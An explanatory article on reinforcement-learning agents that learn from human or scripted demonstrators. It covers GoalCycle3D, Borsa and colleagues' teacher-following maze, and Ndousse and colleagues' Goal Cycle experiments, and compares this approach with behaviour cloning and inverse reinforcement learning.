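# Training environments in which agents learn from human and scripted demonstrators

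## Learning from a demonstrator in the same world

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts it to score higher. Some training environments also contain a second player who already knows how to do the task, so the program can learn from watching as well as from its own attempts. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe one such environment, GoalCycle3D, a simulated three-dimensional world they built at Google DeepMind. In one test, the program steers a blue figure through terrain that is new to it and comes across a red figure whose movements a person controlled. The blue figure follows the red one around obstacles and through a series of coloured spheres, and its score rises. After the red figure disappears, the blue one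 keeps visiting the same spheres in the same order.

The tests used recordings of a human demonstrator. A member of the research team who knew the right order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements beside the program. The program could copy how a human moved, but the demonstrator couldn't see whether it was keeping up.

### Agent, reward, memory

The program is the *agent*, which receives observations and chooses actions. A *demonstrator* is any player in the agent's world whose behaviour gives the agent useful information. The red figure is one, but a demonstrator can also be another trained agent or a script. A script that receives the solution of the task from the environment is an *expert bot*. An agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In GoalCycle3D the actions are movements such as walking, turning,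 jumping and crouching, so the policy determines how the agent moves.

The *reward* is the score that the agent is trained to increase. The blue figure gains a point when it enters a sphere in the correct order and loses a point when it enters a wrong one. It gains nothing for staying near the red figure or moving like it. An *episode* is one run, which here lasts 1,800 time steps. Each new episode starts with the spheres in new positions, a new correct order, and the agent's memory blank.

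The agent senses the world through simulated laser beams. Each beam returns the kind of object that it hits first, the distance, and, for spheres, the colour. The beams don't return the order, so the agent faces *partial observability*, which means that its observations leave out a fact that matters for the reward. A guess at the order is more often wrong than right, so the agent benefits from watching the demonstrator's path, which shows the order.

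Without that gap, copying might never arise. Bhoopchand and colleagues give a short argument for this in the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*. Suppose that the agent could observe everything that determines its reward, and that it kept a table with a separate entry for every state $s$ and action $a$, namely the reward that it can expect in the long run if it takes $a$ in $s$:

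$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose also that the demonstrator's behaviour has no effect on the reward. Then two states that differ only in what the demonstrator is doing have the same entries in the table. The agent can look up the right action from the rest of the state, so training does not favour attention to the demonstrator. GoalCycle3D breaks two of these assumptions, since the order is hidden and a neural network, which treats similar situations alike, replaces the table.

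Once the red demonstrator has left, the agent can't work out the order from any single observation. It needs a *recurrent memory*, a part of the network that carries information forward by taking its own earlier output as input at every step. In this agent, that memory is a layer of 512 units, and any memory of the order after the demonstrator leaves must be held there.

### Two speeds of learning

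"Learning" means two different things in these experiments. A neural network computes with a large set of numbers, its weights. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $r_{t-1}$ for the reward of the step before, and $h_t$ for the contents of the memory. In outline, the agent then works like this:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

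The first formula updates the memory, and the second draws an action from the policy. Training changes $\theta$ slowly. Bhoopchand and colleagues report training their best agent for more than 300 hours at roughly four million steps an hour, or over a billion steps. Within a test episode, $\theta$ is fixed and only $h$ changes, so the blue figure can store what it learns about the spheres in front of it only in $h$, and it has fewer than 1,800 steps to learn it.

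Training across many episodes shapes how the agent learns within one. It keeps changes to the weights $\theta$ that increase reward over whole episodes, and an agent gets more reward if its memory records where a competent player goes. After enough training, the weights contain a procedure for learning a route from another player. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The relevant form here is *in-context imitation*, in which the agent copies a newly seen demonstration from memory within an episode, with its weights fixed.

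An agent of this kind can also learn quickly on its own. Its inputs include the previous reward, so it can enter a sphere, lose a point and remember not to do that again. *Social learning* is learning helped by observing other agents in the same environment, and it can happen at either speed. A demonstrator may only help with training, leaving the agent with one particular route stored in its weights. On a familiar map, following that route looks just like in-context imitation. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore test on tasks kept out of training, where a stored route is useless. They are looking for what they call *cultural transmission*, the agent's gain from a demonstrator both while the demonstrator is present and after it has left.

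This agent learns quickly, but it retains what a person shows it only until the end of the episode, because its memory starts blank in each new one.

### Imitation from recordings

Most work on machine imitation does not put the demonstrator in the agent's world at all. It starts from a data set. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace back to the late 1980s. The data are pairs $(s,a)$, each a situation that the demonstrator was in and the action that the demonstrator took there. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

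$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward and no trial and error. Its well-known weakness is that mistakes compound. A slightly wrong action puts the agent in a situation the demonstrator never met, so the data don't show what to do there and the next action is likely to be worse. For example, a car that has learned only from drivers who stay in lane has never seen how to get back into it. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls policies trained this way "very fragile".

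Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the demonstrator's reasons from the recorded behaviour. It involves finding a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal, then training a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. Any working method therefore needs further assumptions about which reward function to prefer.

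The main attraction of both methods is that they don't need a hand-written reward function, which for many tasks nobody knows how to write. Social learning of the GoalCycle3D kind loses this advantage, because the designer has to specify the reward and also supply a competent player in the training worlds. Bhoopchand and colleagues stress that they trained their agent without any human data, and that older methods need privileged access to demonstrations. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because their expert bots also had privileged access, getting the right order directly from the environment. The method suits a simulation whose designer already knows the solutions, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a task that nobody can script.

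The two approaches also differ in viewpoint. Standard cloning needs first-person recordings, as if the learner itself had acted, while an agent that shares a world with its demonstrator sees the demonstration in the third person through its own sensors. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a person moving a robot's arm through a task while the robot records its joint angles and the forces at its joints. Such data are slow to collect and sometimes impossible to get. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs first-person demonstrations too, whereas people learn by watching others. A growing number of methods now learn from states or video alone, without recorded actions, so the difference is more a matter of habit than of principle.

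As I read the formulas above, whether the agent can decline to copy the demonstrator depends on what it has to go by besides the demonstration.

[Correction: the sentence above contains a slip and should read: "Whether the agent may decline to copy depends on what else it has to go by."]

A cloned policy learns only from the demonstrations. To handle flawed ones, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a variant that trains a first policy on everything, then gives less weight to recorded actions that this policy finds improbable. This reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time keeps its full weight. An agent trained by inverse reinforcement learning can depart from the demonstrator's actions, and even improve on them, but it still infers its goal from the demonstrator. An agent with its own reward can ignore the other player. Bhoopchand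 and colleagues note that the best policy in a world with other players is therefore at least as good as the best policy in the same world without them, though training may not find that policy. Once the agent's weights are fixed, it copies in the circumstances where copying increased its reward during training, whether or not copying still does.

On a new task, behaviour cloning generally needs new demonstrations and another round of training. A reward function recovered by inverse reinforcement learning can carry over when the surroundings change and the goal stays the same, but a new goal requires new demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning that follows takes a lot of computation. In-context imitation needs one demonstration and no further training. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems could already imitate from a few first-person examples. Their own agent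 learned to imitate from reward alone, and it watches the demonstrator from the outside. A new task here means only a different order of spheres on different terrain, within a family of tasks that training covered broadly.

### The correspondence problem

A learner that watches a demonstrator from the outside has to translate the movement it sees into a movement of its own, which is known as the correspondence problem. *Imitation by social interaction?*, a study of a minimal computer model of imitation, gives the example of someone wiggling her ears, where we can see the movement but not how she produces it. First-person recordings avoid this problem because the actions in them are already expressed as the learner's own.

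In robotics, the learner's body also differs from the demonstrator's. A robot arm may have different joints, limits and motors from the arm it is meant to copy, and *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) lists this among the core questions that have been open for decades. Behaviour cloning fails if the bodies are too different. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem but needs more computation, because the learner has to work out with its own body how to earn the inferred reward. *DIRIGENt* (2025) reviews other remedies, including choosing the robot's posture to minimise the difference between its joints and the demonstrator's, and altering the video of a person until it looks like a video of the robot.

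Stadie and colleagues addressed the visual part of the problem. They trained a classifier to distinguish expert from inexpert behaviour in camera images, and rewarded the learner when the classifier labelled its behaviour expert. This alone fails when the demonstrator and the learner appear in different settings, because the classifier can rely on the camera angle or the colour of an object. They therefore added a second classifier to predict which setting an image comes from, and trained the features shared by both classifiers to make that prediction fail. Ideally, the features then retain only what expert behaviour looks like from either viewpoint. The method worked on three simple simulated tasks, including two where the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees.

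In GoalCycle3D, the agent never receives the demonstrator's actions or a mapping from the demonstrator's movements to its own, so it has to find a mapping through reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues present this as a solution to the correspondence problem. In a sense it is, but the problem is mild here because both figures have the same simulated body and the reward depends only on which sphere comes next. The agent can succeed by going where the demonstrator went, without copying any of its gestures. A task that required copying a specific body movement would be a harder test.

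### What a person could pass on

*Human priors* are the knowledge, habits and values that a system takes from people instead of finding by trial and error. Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning supply them through data collected beforehand. Some researchers now propose to train agents mainly on their own experience, which would leave less room for such data. A demonstrator in the same world can also supply human priors, and can do so while the agent is acting. In the GoalCycle3D episode, the recorded player passed on only knowledge, by showing the order of the spheres, while the environment determined what earned a point. People who guide an agent usually care about both what it knows and what it aims for. If agents learn mainly from their own trials, can a person who is present still teach them what people know and want?

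## A learner that follows a teacher who knows the goal

GoalCycle3D had a much simpler predecessor in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2017). The paper tests whether an ordinary reinforcement learner would start to use another player when its only incentive was its own reward. The learner moves through a two-room grid maze. Each episode starts with the goal in one of the eight room corners, chosen at random. A second player, the teacher, always sees the goal and walks to it. The learner earns its reward for reaching the goal and gets nothing for approaching or copying the teacher.

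*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) describes a scripted teacher, or expert bot, that does its own task whether or not the learner is watching. When the teacher reaches the goal, it reappears at a random spot and walks to the goal again, so a learner that has lost track of it gets another chance to watch.

The learner uses A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm widely used at the time. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. An action becomes more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Nothing in the algorithm refers to other players, so it treats the teacher like any other moving object in the image.

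### What the teacher's route is worth

Suppose that the learner can't see the goal and has to check the corners one by one, never visiting the same one twice. The goal is equally likely to be in the first corner it tries, the second, and so on up to the eighth, so the average number of visits is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+8}{8} = 4.5$$

If the learner sees the teacher walk into one of the rooms and stay there, four corners remain and the average number of visits falls by two, to 2.5. If it sees which corner the teacher reaches, it needs only one visit. These counts ignore walking distance and the time spent watching, but they show that even a vague hint can be useful.

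Borsa and colleagues give a general form of this argument. Let $t$ be the active task, which here means the corner that holds the goal. The tasks differ only in their reward. Split the learner's observation into $s_c$, the part it can control, such as its own position, and $s_{\neg c}$, the part it can't, such as the teacher's position. The teacher must not block the learner or alter its reward, so the two parts change separately:

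$$\tilde P(s_c', s_{\neg c}' \mid s_c, s_{\neg c}, a) = P(s_c' \mid s_c, a)\; P_{\pi_e}(s_{\neg c}' \mid s_{\neg c})$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the teacher's policy. Without a teacher, the learner can only have policies of the form $\pi(a \mid s_c)$. With one, it can also have policies of the form $\pi(a \mid s_c, s_{\neg c})$. This larger set includes all the old policies, because the learner can always act as if the teacher weren't there. The best policy in the larger set is therefore at least as good as the best in the smaller one:

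$$\max_{\pi(a \mid s_c,\, s_{\neg c})} \mathbb{E}_t\big[V_t^{\pi}\big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a \mid s_c)} \mathbb{E}_t\big[V_t^{\pi}\big]$$

where $V_t^{\pi}$ is the long-run reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in task $t$. Bhoopchand and colleagues later used the same reasoning for GoalCycle3D.

The learner does better than this minimum only if the teacher's behaviour carries information about $t$. Suppose that some function $\varphi$ recovers the task from what the teacher does, so that $t = \varphi(s_{\neg c})$. The learner can then switch to whichever policy is best for that task:

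$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s_c, s_{\neg c}) = \pi^*_{\varphi(s_{\neg c})}(a \mid s_c)$$

In the maze, this is the learner that visits one corner. The function may need several observations in a row, since a teacher standing in a doorway could be going either way. If the teacher wandered about at random, all eight corners would stay equally likely however long the learner watched. (A learner without memory might still use the moving figure as a clock to vary its search, but it wouldn't be learning anything from the teacher about the goal.)

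Adding a teacher also gives the learner more to observe, and if the teacher is no use, the learner has to learn to ignore it.

### Imitation and information seeking

Borsa and colleagues distinguish two ways of using the teacher. In *imitation*, the learner does what the teacher does. It doesn't receive the teacher's actions, but on a grid where moves are deterministic it can infer them by comparing the teacher's successive positions. This requires memory or an input that covers several time steps. The learner also has to get close to the teacher first, because the same moves from a different starting point lead somewhere else.

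In *information seeking*, the learner watches the teacher to find out which task is active, then acts on its own policy. It must be able to navigate the maze, but it doesn't have to take the teacher's route or even have the same goal.

Borsa and colleagues built two small tests in which imitation is not enough. Each has two fruits that look identical to the learner. In the first test, one fruit gives the learner +1 and the teacher −1, and the other does the reverse. Only the teacher knows which is which. A learner with memory learned to see which fruit the teacher was heading for and go to the other.

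In the second test, both players get +1 for one fruit and −0.1 for the other, and neither can tell the fruits apart. The teacher picks one at random and briefly changes colour to show whether the choice was good. A learner with memory learned to wait for the teacher to try a fruit, watch the colour, and then go straight to the right one. The benefit was small, because a learner with memory would make the mistake at most once on its own. Still, a learner can benefit from watching a player that knows no more than it does, because it can see how that player's choice turned out.

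### With the goal shown and with it hidden

In the maze, Borsa and colleagues compared four conditions, with the goal shown or hidden and the teacher present or absent. The learner saw the whole maze from above, and they measured the average number of steps it took to reach the goal. When the learner could see the goal, the teacher neither changed its final performance nor slowed its training. When the goal was hidden, learners with and without a teacher did about equally well at first, but those with a teacher improved markedly later in training.

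The researchers ran these comparisons with a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and with a recurrent one with 32 memory units. They describe the same pattern for both. Strict imitation needs two successive observations, but a learner can chase the teacher by knowing only where it is now, and chasing was enough to reach the goal.

Borsa and colleagues then continued the training in two larger mazes, adding a room each time. A learner that had already trained in the smaller maze improved faster than one that started from scratch, whether or not it could see the goal. In the largest maze with the goal hidden, a learner without a teacher sometimes failed to finish the task. The learner with a teacher succeeded in almost every episode nearly as soon as it entered the new maze, because it had already learned to rely on the teacher in two rooms.

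A view from above makes it easy to keep track of the teacher. In another set of runs, the learner saw only a window about the size of one room, centred on itself, so it had to stay near the teacher to learn from it. These runs began in a single room, where the teacher didn't help. With two rooms and a hidden goal, the learner with a teacher did better than the one without. In the two largest mazes, learners with a teacher matched or slightly outperformed a lone learner that could see the goal whenever it came into the window. The goal is usually outside the window in a large maze, so the teacher's route is informative even when the goal isn't deliberately hidden.

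The corner count helps explain why the single room gave no benefit. With $n$ possible corners, a perfect hint saves $(n+1)/2 - 1 = (n-1)/2$ visits on average, which is 1.5 visits in one room and 3.5 in two. Borsa and colleagues likewise suggest that the learner begins to attend to the teacher once the possible gain over searching blindly is large enough. The inequality allows for any gain, however small, but training seems to need a larger one.

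### Acting without the teacher

The trained learner looked for the teacher, got as close as it could, and followed it to the goal. This worked in a maze of nine rooms without further training. When Borsa and colleagues gave the learner four diagonal moves that the teacher lacked, it used them more than half of the time and took shortcuts, so it was not copying the teacher move for move.

Without the teacher, the learner went to a goal if it could see one. Otherwise, it stayed in the room where it had started and waited for the teacher to appear. Although it had been through this maze many times, it had never needed to learn the layout because it could follow the teacher, whereas a pure information seeker would have needed to learn it.

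Borsa and colleagues removed the learner's dependence on the teacher by hiding the teacher more and more often. They first hid it with a probability of 0.25, then raised this to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, later to 0.75, and finally to 1. By the end the learner could handle the maze alone, but only through further training in a maze it knew, and it retained what it had learned in its weights. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that earlier agents of this kind did not recall a demonstration within an episode, which was the ability they wanted agents to learn in GoalCycle3D. If the goal is hidden in a new episode with no teacher, even a learner that knows the maze perfectly still has to search the corners.

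Borsa and colleagues repeated the exercise in a physics simulator, with a four-legged learner and a rolling ball as its teacher. They first trained the two in a small room where only the teacher could see the goal. They then moved the learner to two rooms, gave it a new, already competent teacher, and let both see the goal. The learner stayed near the teacher and reached the goal much earlier in training than a four-legged agent without a teacher. The learner and teacher could bump into each other, contrary to the theory's assumption, and Borsa and colleagues suspect that this is partly why learning later slowed down. By the end, the agents trained with and without a teacher performed equally well alone.

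### When reward cannot teach copying

The argument about larger sets of policies doesn't show when a learner has a reason to watch the demonstrator. The earlier argument about tables rests on a lemma in the preprint of the GoalCycle3D study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Under this lemma, reward cannot teach an agent to copy a demonstrator if the agent observes everything and looks up its values in a table, and the demonstrator doesn't affect the reward.

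In the two-room maze, for example, a learner that can see the goal already sees anything useful that the teacher's route would reveal.

Hiding the goal changes this. Write $g$ for the goal's corner and $h$ for everything that the learner has observed so far in the episode. The reward it can expect from its next move $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = \sum_{g} \Pr(g \mid h)\; r_g(s_c, a)$$

where $r_g(s_c,a)$ is the reward for that move if the goal is at $g$. The teacher's route changes the probabilities $\Pr(g \mid h)$, and with them the value of each move. The teacher still doesn't cause the reward. The hidden goal determines both where the teacher walks and where the learner gets paid, so the two are correlated, and reinforcement learning can exploit the correlation.

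The lemma's assumption of a tabular learner also matters, because a neural network might learn to follow a figure more easily than it learns a separate route to every goal, even when the goal is visible. With the goal shown and a view from above, the maze met every condition of the lemma except the table, and the teacher did not improve the final result. There, at least, the teacher's benefit depended on the goal being hidden. GoalCycle3D both hid the goal and used a neural network, so its success can't show which of the two mattered. The four-legged learner did follow a teacher towards a goal it could see, but it had learned to do so earlier, when the goal was hidden.

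The lemma applies to what an agent can learn from reward alone. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2011) had already described a learner whose learning rule lets it benefit from watching a mentor in a fully observed world. When the mentor moves from one state to another, the learner uses that transition to update its own estimates, including those for states it has never visited. It doesn't need to know which action the mentor took or share the mentor's goal. In some tasks this speeds up learning greatly. Borsa's learner had no such rule, so it had to discover through its reward that the teacher was useful.

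A designer who wants copying to emerge from reward therefore has to hide information the learner needs, and add a player whose visible behaviour depends on it. The hidden information also has to change between episodes. If the goal were always in the same corner, the learner could store the route in its weights and would soon stop needing the teacher. As the single room suggests, finding the answer alone also has to be hard enough that watching the teacher earns more reward. Copying is harder to get when the teacher is more skilled but sees no more than the learner does. Ndousse and colleagues found that agents trained with plain reinforcement learning usually fail to benefit from such experts.

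## Goal Cycle: independent agents that learn from skilled ones

A teacher who can see a hidden goal is a special case. The people around a household robot or a self-driving car mostly see what the machine sees, and their advantage over it is skill. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) asked whether a learner can benefit from being around more skilled agents in *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization*, the first version of *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their experts have no private information about the task. Each one works for its own reward and gains nothing when the learner succeeds, so it has no reason to teach.

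### Three tiles in an unknown order

The experiments take place in Goal Cycle, a 13 by 13 grid environment and the two-dimensional forerunner of GoalCycle3D. Each episode starts with obstacles and three identical yellow goal tiles scattered over the grid. The tiles have a correct order that no agent can see. An agent gets +1 for the first tile it enters, whichever one that is, then +1 for each tile in the correct order and −1.5 for each wrong one. The order repeats, so an agent that knows it can keep collecting points until the episode ends. A training run of 1.5 million episodes took 375 million steps, or 250 steps per episode.

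Each agent sees a window of 7 by 7 squares as a small colour image and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Agents can walk through one another, so an expert can't block the learner.

The agents also change colour. People and other animals prefer to learn from individuals who seem successful, a tendency known as prestige bias, and Ndousse and colleagues gave their agents a visible cue of this kind. The environment keeps a running prestige score $c$ for each agent:

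$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.99\,c_t + r_t & \text{if } r_t \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } r_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

It then uses the function $1/(1+e^{-c})$ to convert $c$ into a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of blue in the agent's colour. The rest is red. An agent that collects a point every ten steps soon has a score of about 10 and looks almost pure blue. If it stops collecting, its score halves in about 69 steps, and one wrong tile resets it to zero immediately. (Under this formula, an agent with a score of zero would be purple, although the paper describes it as red.) Agents can also see their own colour, so they can check whether the last tile was the right one.

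### Why exploration stalls

Suppose that an agent working alone has just entered its first tile. Two tiles remain, one right and one wrong, and the agent can't tell them apart. On average, a guess is worth

$$0.5(1) + 0.5(-1.5) = -0.25$$

The guess is well worth making. Three tiles allow only two cycles, so even a wrong guess reveals the correct order, and from then on the agent can earn a full point on every tile. If there is time for $m$ more tiles, guessing is worth about $m - 0.25$ points, while standing still earns nothing. But the agent can collect those $m$ points only if it remembers how the guess turned out and acts on it, and an untrained agent does neither. It moves haphazardly between tiles and loses a quarter of a point per visit on average, so training makes the visits rarer. In the end it enters one tile for the guaranteed point and avoids the others, so it no longer has the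 experiences that would show it that guessing increases its reward.

To produce experts that had escaped this trap, Ndousse and colleagues started with a smaller penalty and raised it gradually. With a penalty of $p$, a guess is worth $(1-p)/2$ on average, which is +0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, zero when $p$ is 1 and −0.25 when $p$ is 1.5. In one run, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 before the researchers raised it to 1. The agent had already learned to use the answer by the time guessing lost reward on average.

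The experts are therefore good at exploring. In a new episode they know no more about the order than the learner does, so they also have to guess.

### Why watching teaches nothing by itself

Once an expert has found the order of the goals, nearby agents can see that order by watching the expert move between them. Borsa and colleagues' argument about larger sets of policies implies that some policy exploits this information. Ndousse and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may never find that policy.

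They use the example of a room with a locked door. The only reward is at a goal on the other side, and to reach it an agent must pick up a key and open the door, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. An expert does it while the learner looks on. Ideally the learner would now know that the door can open. A policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it receives, changes its weights $\theta$ in the direction

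$$\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the weights that would make the chosen action more probable, and $R_t$, the discounted reward still to come, scales that change. If the learner doesn't reach the goal in this episode, every reward $r$ is zero, so every $R_t$ and the whole sum are zero too. The learner sees the open door in one of the observations $s_t$, but this doesn't change the weights.

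Most practical algorithms subtract a critic's estimate from $R_t$, but this doesn't help here because a critic trained without any rewards learns to predict zero. Methods that learn values have the same problem slightly later. At first a network's value estimates are small random numbers, and fitting them to one another teaches it a little about which situations follow which. Without rewards, all the estimates eventually shrink to zero, so the network can output the correct value for the open door, which is zero, without having learned anything about doors.

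Rewards are less sparse in Goal Cycle, because every agent gets a point for its first tile. However, $R_t$ counts only the rewards after step $t$. If a learner has settled into stopping after one tile, $R_t$ is zero at every later step, when it could be watching an expert go round the tiles.

This obstacle differs from the one in the GoalCycle3D lemma, where the demonstrator has nothing useful to add. In Goal Cycle, paying attention to the expert helps a great deal, but the learner has to benefit from it at least once before reward can reinforce it. Borsa's maze made that first benefit easy to get, because a learner that wandered near the teacher would sometimes reach the goal, and going to a wrong corner only wasted time.

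### Predicting the next image

Ndousse and colleagues added an *auxiliary loss*, an extra prediction task that shapes what the network represents. Additional layers take the network's encoding of the current image together with the action that the agent has chosen, and predict the next image. Training reduces the average error

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

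where $s_{t+1}$ is the image that the agent actually sees next and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted one. The error doesn't depend on reward. When an expert crosses the learner's view, the prediction is wrong until the network can anticipate where the expert will go, and the resulting gradient changes the layers that the policy also uses. The learner never receives the expert's actions or observations. It has to model the expert only because the expert's movements are part of what changes the picture.

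This loss does not reward following. It gives the network a representation that includes the expert, but the policy still has to learn from reward that the expert is worth following. The loss probably helps because, when the learner follows the expert by accident and earns reward, the network can already distinguish being behind the expert from being elsewhere, so the reward can reinforce following. The loss depends only on what the learner sees, so an expert outside the 7 by 7 window contributes nothing to it.

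The rest of the learner was standard. It had a recurrent memory of 192 units and trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network had about 670,000 weights, and a full training run took about 30 hours on a desktop computer.

### Results by seed

Training from a different random starting point, or seed, can produce a very different agent. Ndousse and colleagues used five seeds for each condition and reported the results for each seed separately.

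Agents that trained alone with the prediction loss all ended up stopping after one tile, for a return of at most 1. Agents that trained beside experts without the loss did the same in all five runs. When agents trained with both the experts and the loss, four of the five outscored the experts they had trained with.

The researchers also tried a loss that made the network reconstruct the current image instead of predicting the next one. This requires the network to represent where the expert is, but not where the expert will go. These agents also learned from the experts, but scored lower than the ones that predicted. This fits the idea that modelling the expert's behaviour helps, but also suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply detecting that the expert is there.

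There were only five runs, and the results were bimodal, with some agents reaching expert level, others failing completely, and little in between. The average therefore doesn't describe any actual agent, which is why Ndousse and colleagues left out confidence intervals. If the prediction loss made no difference, a split as uneven as four successes in five runs versus none in five would occur by chance roughly one time in twenty (by Fisher's exact test). This is decent evidence that the loss matters in this environment, but it doesn't show how often a new run would succeed.

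### The expert pays for the guess

Most of the successful learners scored higher than the experts they had learned the order from. An expert has to guess its second tile, and half of the time it loses 1.5 points, an average of 0.75 points per episode. A learner that waits can see where the expert goes and whether its colour resets, then follow the correct order without guessing and avoid the penalty. Borsa's learner similarly waited for its teacher to try one of two identical fruits.

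The penalty also made following the experts worthwhile. When Ndousse and colleagues set it to zero, the learners still had experts beside them but worked out the order by themselves. In a later test with four tiles, they scored similarly to the experts, which had also learned to explore alone. Animals likewise rely on social learning most when finding out for themselves takes a lot of effort or is dangerous. For designers, this means that the amount of copying depends on how heavily the environment penalizes exploring alone.

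Agents learned less from less capable experts. Learners with imperfect experts still did better than agents trained alone, but only one seed in five outscored its experts, compared with four in five when the experts were near-optimal. With so few runs, chance could produce a gap of that size about a fifth of the time. The experiment tested weaker experts but not misleading ones.

### In unfamiliar worlds

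Ndousse and colleagues tested whether the trained agents had only memorised the three-tile game. They froze the agents' weights and put the agents in new environments with new experts that were good at the new task.

The closest of these was Goal Cycle with four tiles. Four tiles allow six cycles instead of two, and the expected reward for the first guess is now $\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1.5) \approx -0.67$. The experts from the three-tile game kept entering tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores. Agents trained alone also did poorly, but the social learners kept scoring well by following the new experts.

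Four Rooms was less familiar to the agents. It is a 17 by 17 grid with internal walls, which they had rarely encountered, and a single goal in one of sixteen corners. The reward for reaching the goal falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode. A perfect hint saves an average of 7.5 corner visits, counted the same way as for Borsa's maze. The three-tile experts did moderately well, and the social learners did better. In the published version, the researchers added a 19 by 19 maze and placed two randomly moving agents in it alongside the experts. The social learners still outperformed the comparison agents, so they had not simply learned to follow any moving agent.

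Imitation learning did worse. Ndousse and colleagues trained a version of the network by behaviour cloning on recordings of the experts. According to the abstract of the published version, these agents generalised poorly and failed the transfer tasks. Social learners transfer better because they learn to make use of whichever expert is present, while a clone learns what the expert did in the three-tile game.

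Two things limit these results. The scores reported for the four-tile and Four Rooms tests are averages over the best three of five seeds, so they describe successful training runs and leave out the failures. All the new tasks are also navigation tasks in which a learner can mostly succeed by going where the expert goes, as Ndousse and colleagues acknowledge. Following an expert is a narrower skill than learning a technique from one, and it would not help a learner whose expert was assembling something by hand.

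### Dependence on company

Ndousse and colleagues tracked one of the successful agents through training, regularly testing it alone in the three-tile game and with experts in the four-tile game. Early on, it did well alone and badly in the four-tile game. The presence of experts had apparently helped it learn the game, but it was playing by exploring for itself. After about 500,000 episodes, it did well in the four-tile game with new experts, but its performance alone declined. It followed experts when they were around and refrained from exploring without them.

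Borsa's learner behaved much the same way when it had no teacher, waiting in its room for one to arrive. In Goal Cycle this policy is also cautious, since a wrong guess brings a large penalty, but it leaves the agent unable to do the task alone.

To fix this, the researchers gave the same agent 75% solo episodes and only 25% with experts from about the 500,000th episode on. The agent kept its ability to play the three-tile game alone and still learned to follow experts in the four-tile game. In effect, it had learned to check whether anyone was there to follow. Borsa and colleagues had also withdrawn the teacher gradually, but their learner ended up with knowledge of one maze, while this agent could still play both alone and by following experts.

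Ndousse and colleagues emphasise that the agent's solo performance exceeded that of agents trained only alone, and conclude that social learning gave it skills it could not have discovered by itself. The comparison is accurate, but the agents trained alone were a weak baseline because they had got stuck at one point per episode. The experts had learned the same game alone by starting with a small penalty, so a gentler penalty schedule can also overcome the exploration problem. The result also comes from a single seed, and the researchers did not explore other ways of mixing the episodes.

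A simulation from 2026 suggests that dependence comes partly from how the learner stores what it experiences. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, placed learners in 10 by 10 grid worlds with four possible reward sites. An expert accompanied the learner for ten episodes and then disappeared for another ten. The researchers built the following into the learner's policy:

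$$\pi = (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{own}} + \omega\,\pi_{\text{follow}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{own}}$ acts on the learner's own value estimates, $\pi_{\text{follow}}$ steps towards the expert's last known position, and $\omega$ sets the balance between them. One version of the learner kept only a table of values. The other also recorded where each action led, and used this model of the world to simulate moves between real steps.

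Across 1,000 simulations, both versions of the follower beat every solo learner while the expert was present. After the expert left, the performance of the follower with only a table of values collapsed, falling below that of a solo learner of the same kind. Keßler and colleagues suggest that it had depended so heavily on the expert that its values were unreliable anywhere off the expert's paths. The follower with a model kept improving and eventually overtook all the others. The learners with models also recovered when the researchers swapped two of the rewards after the expert left.

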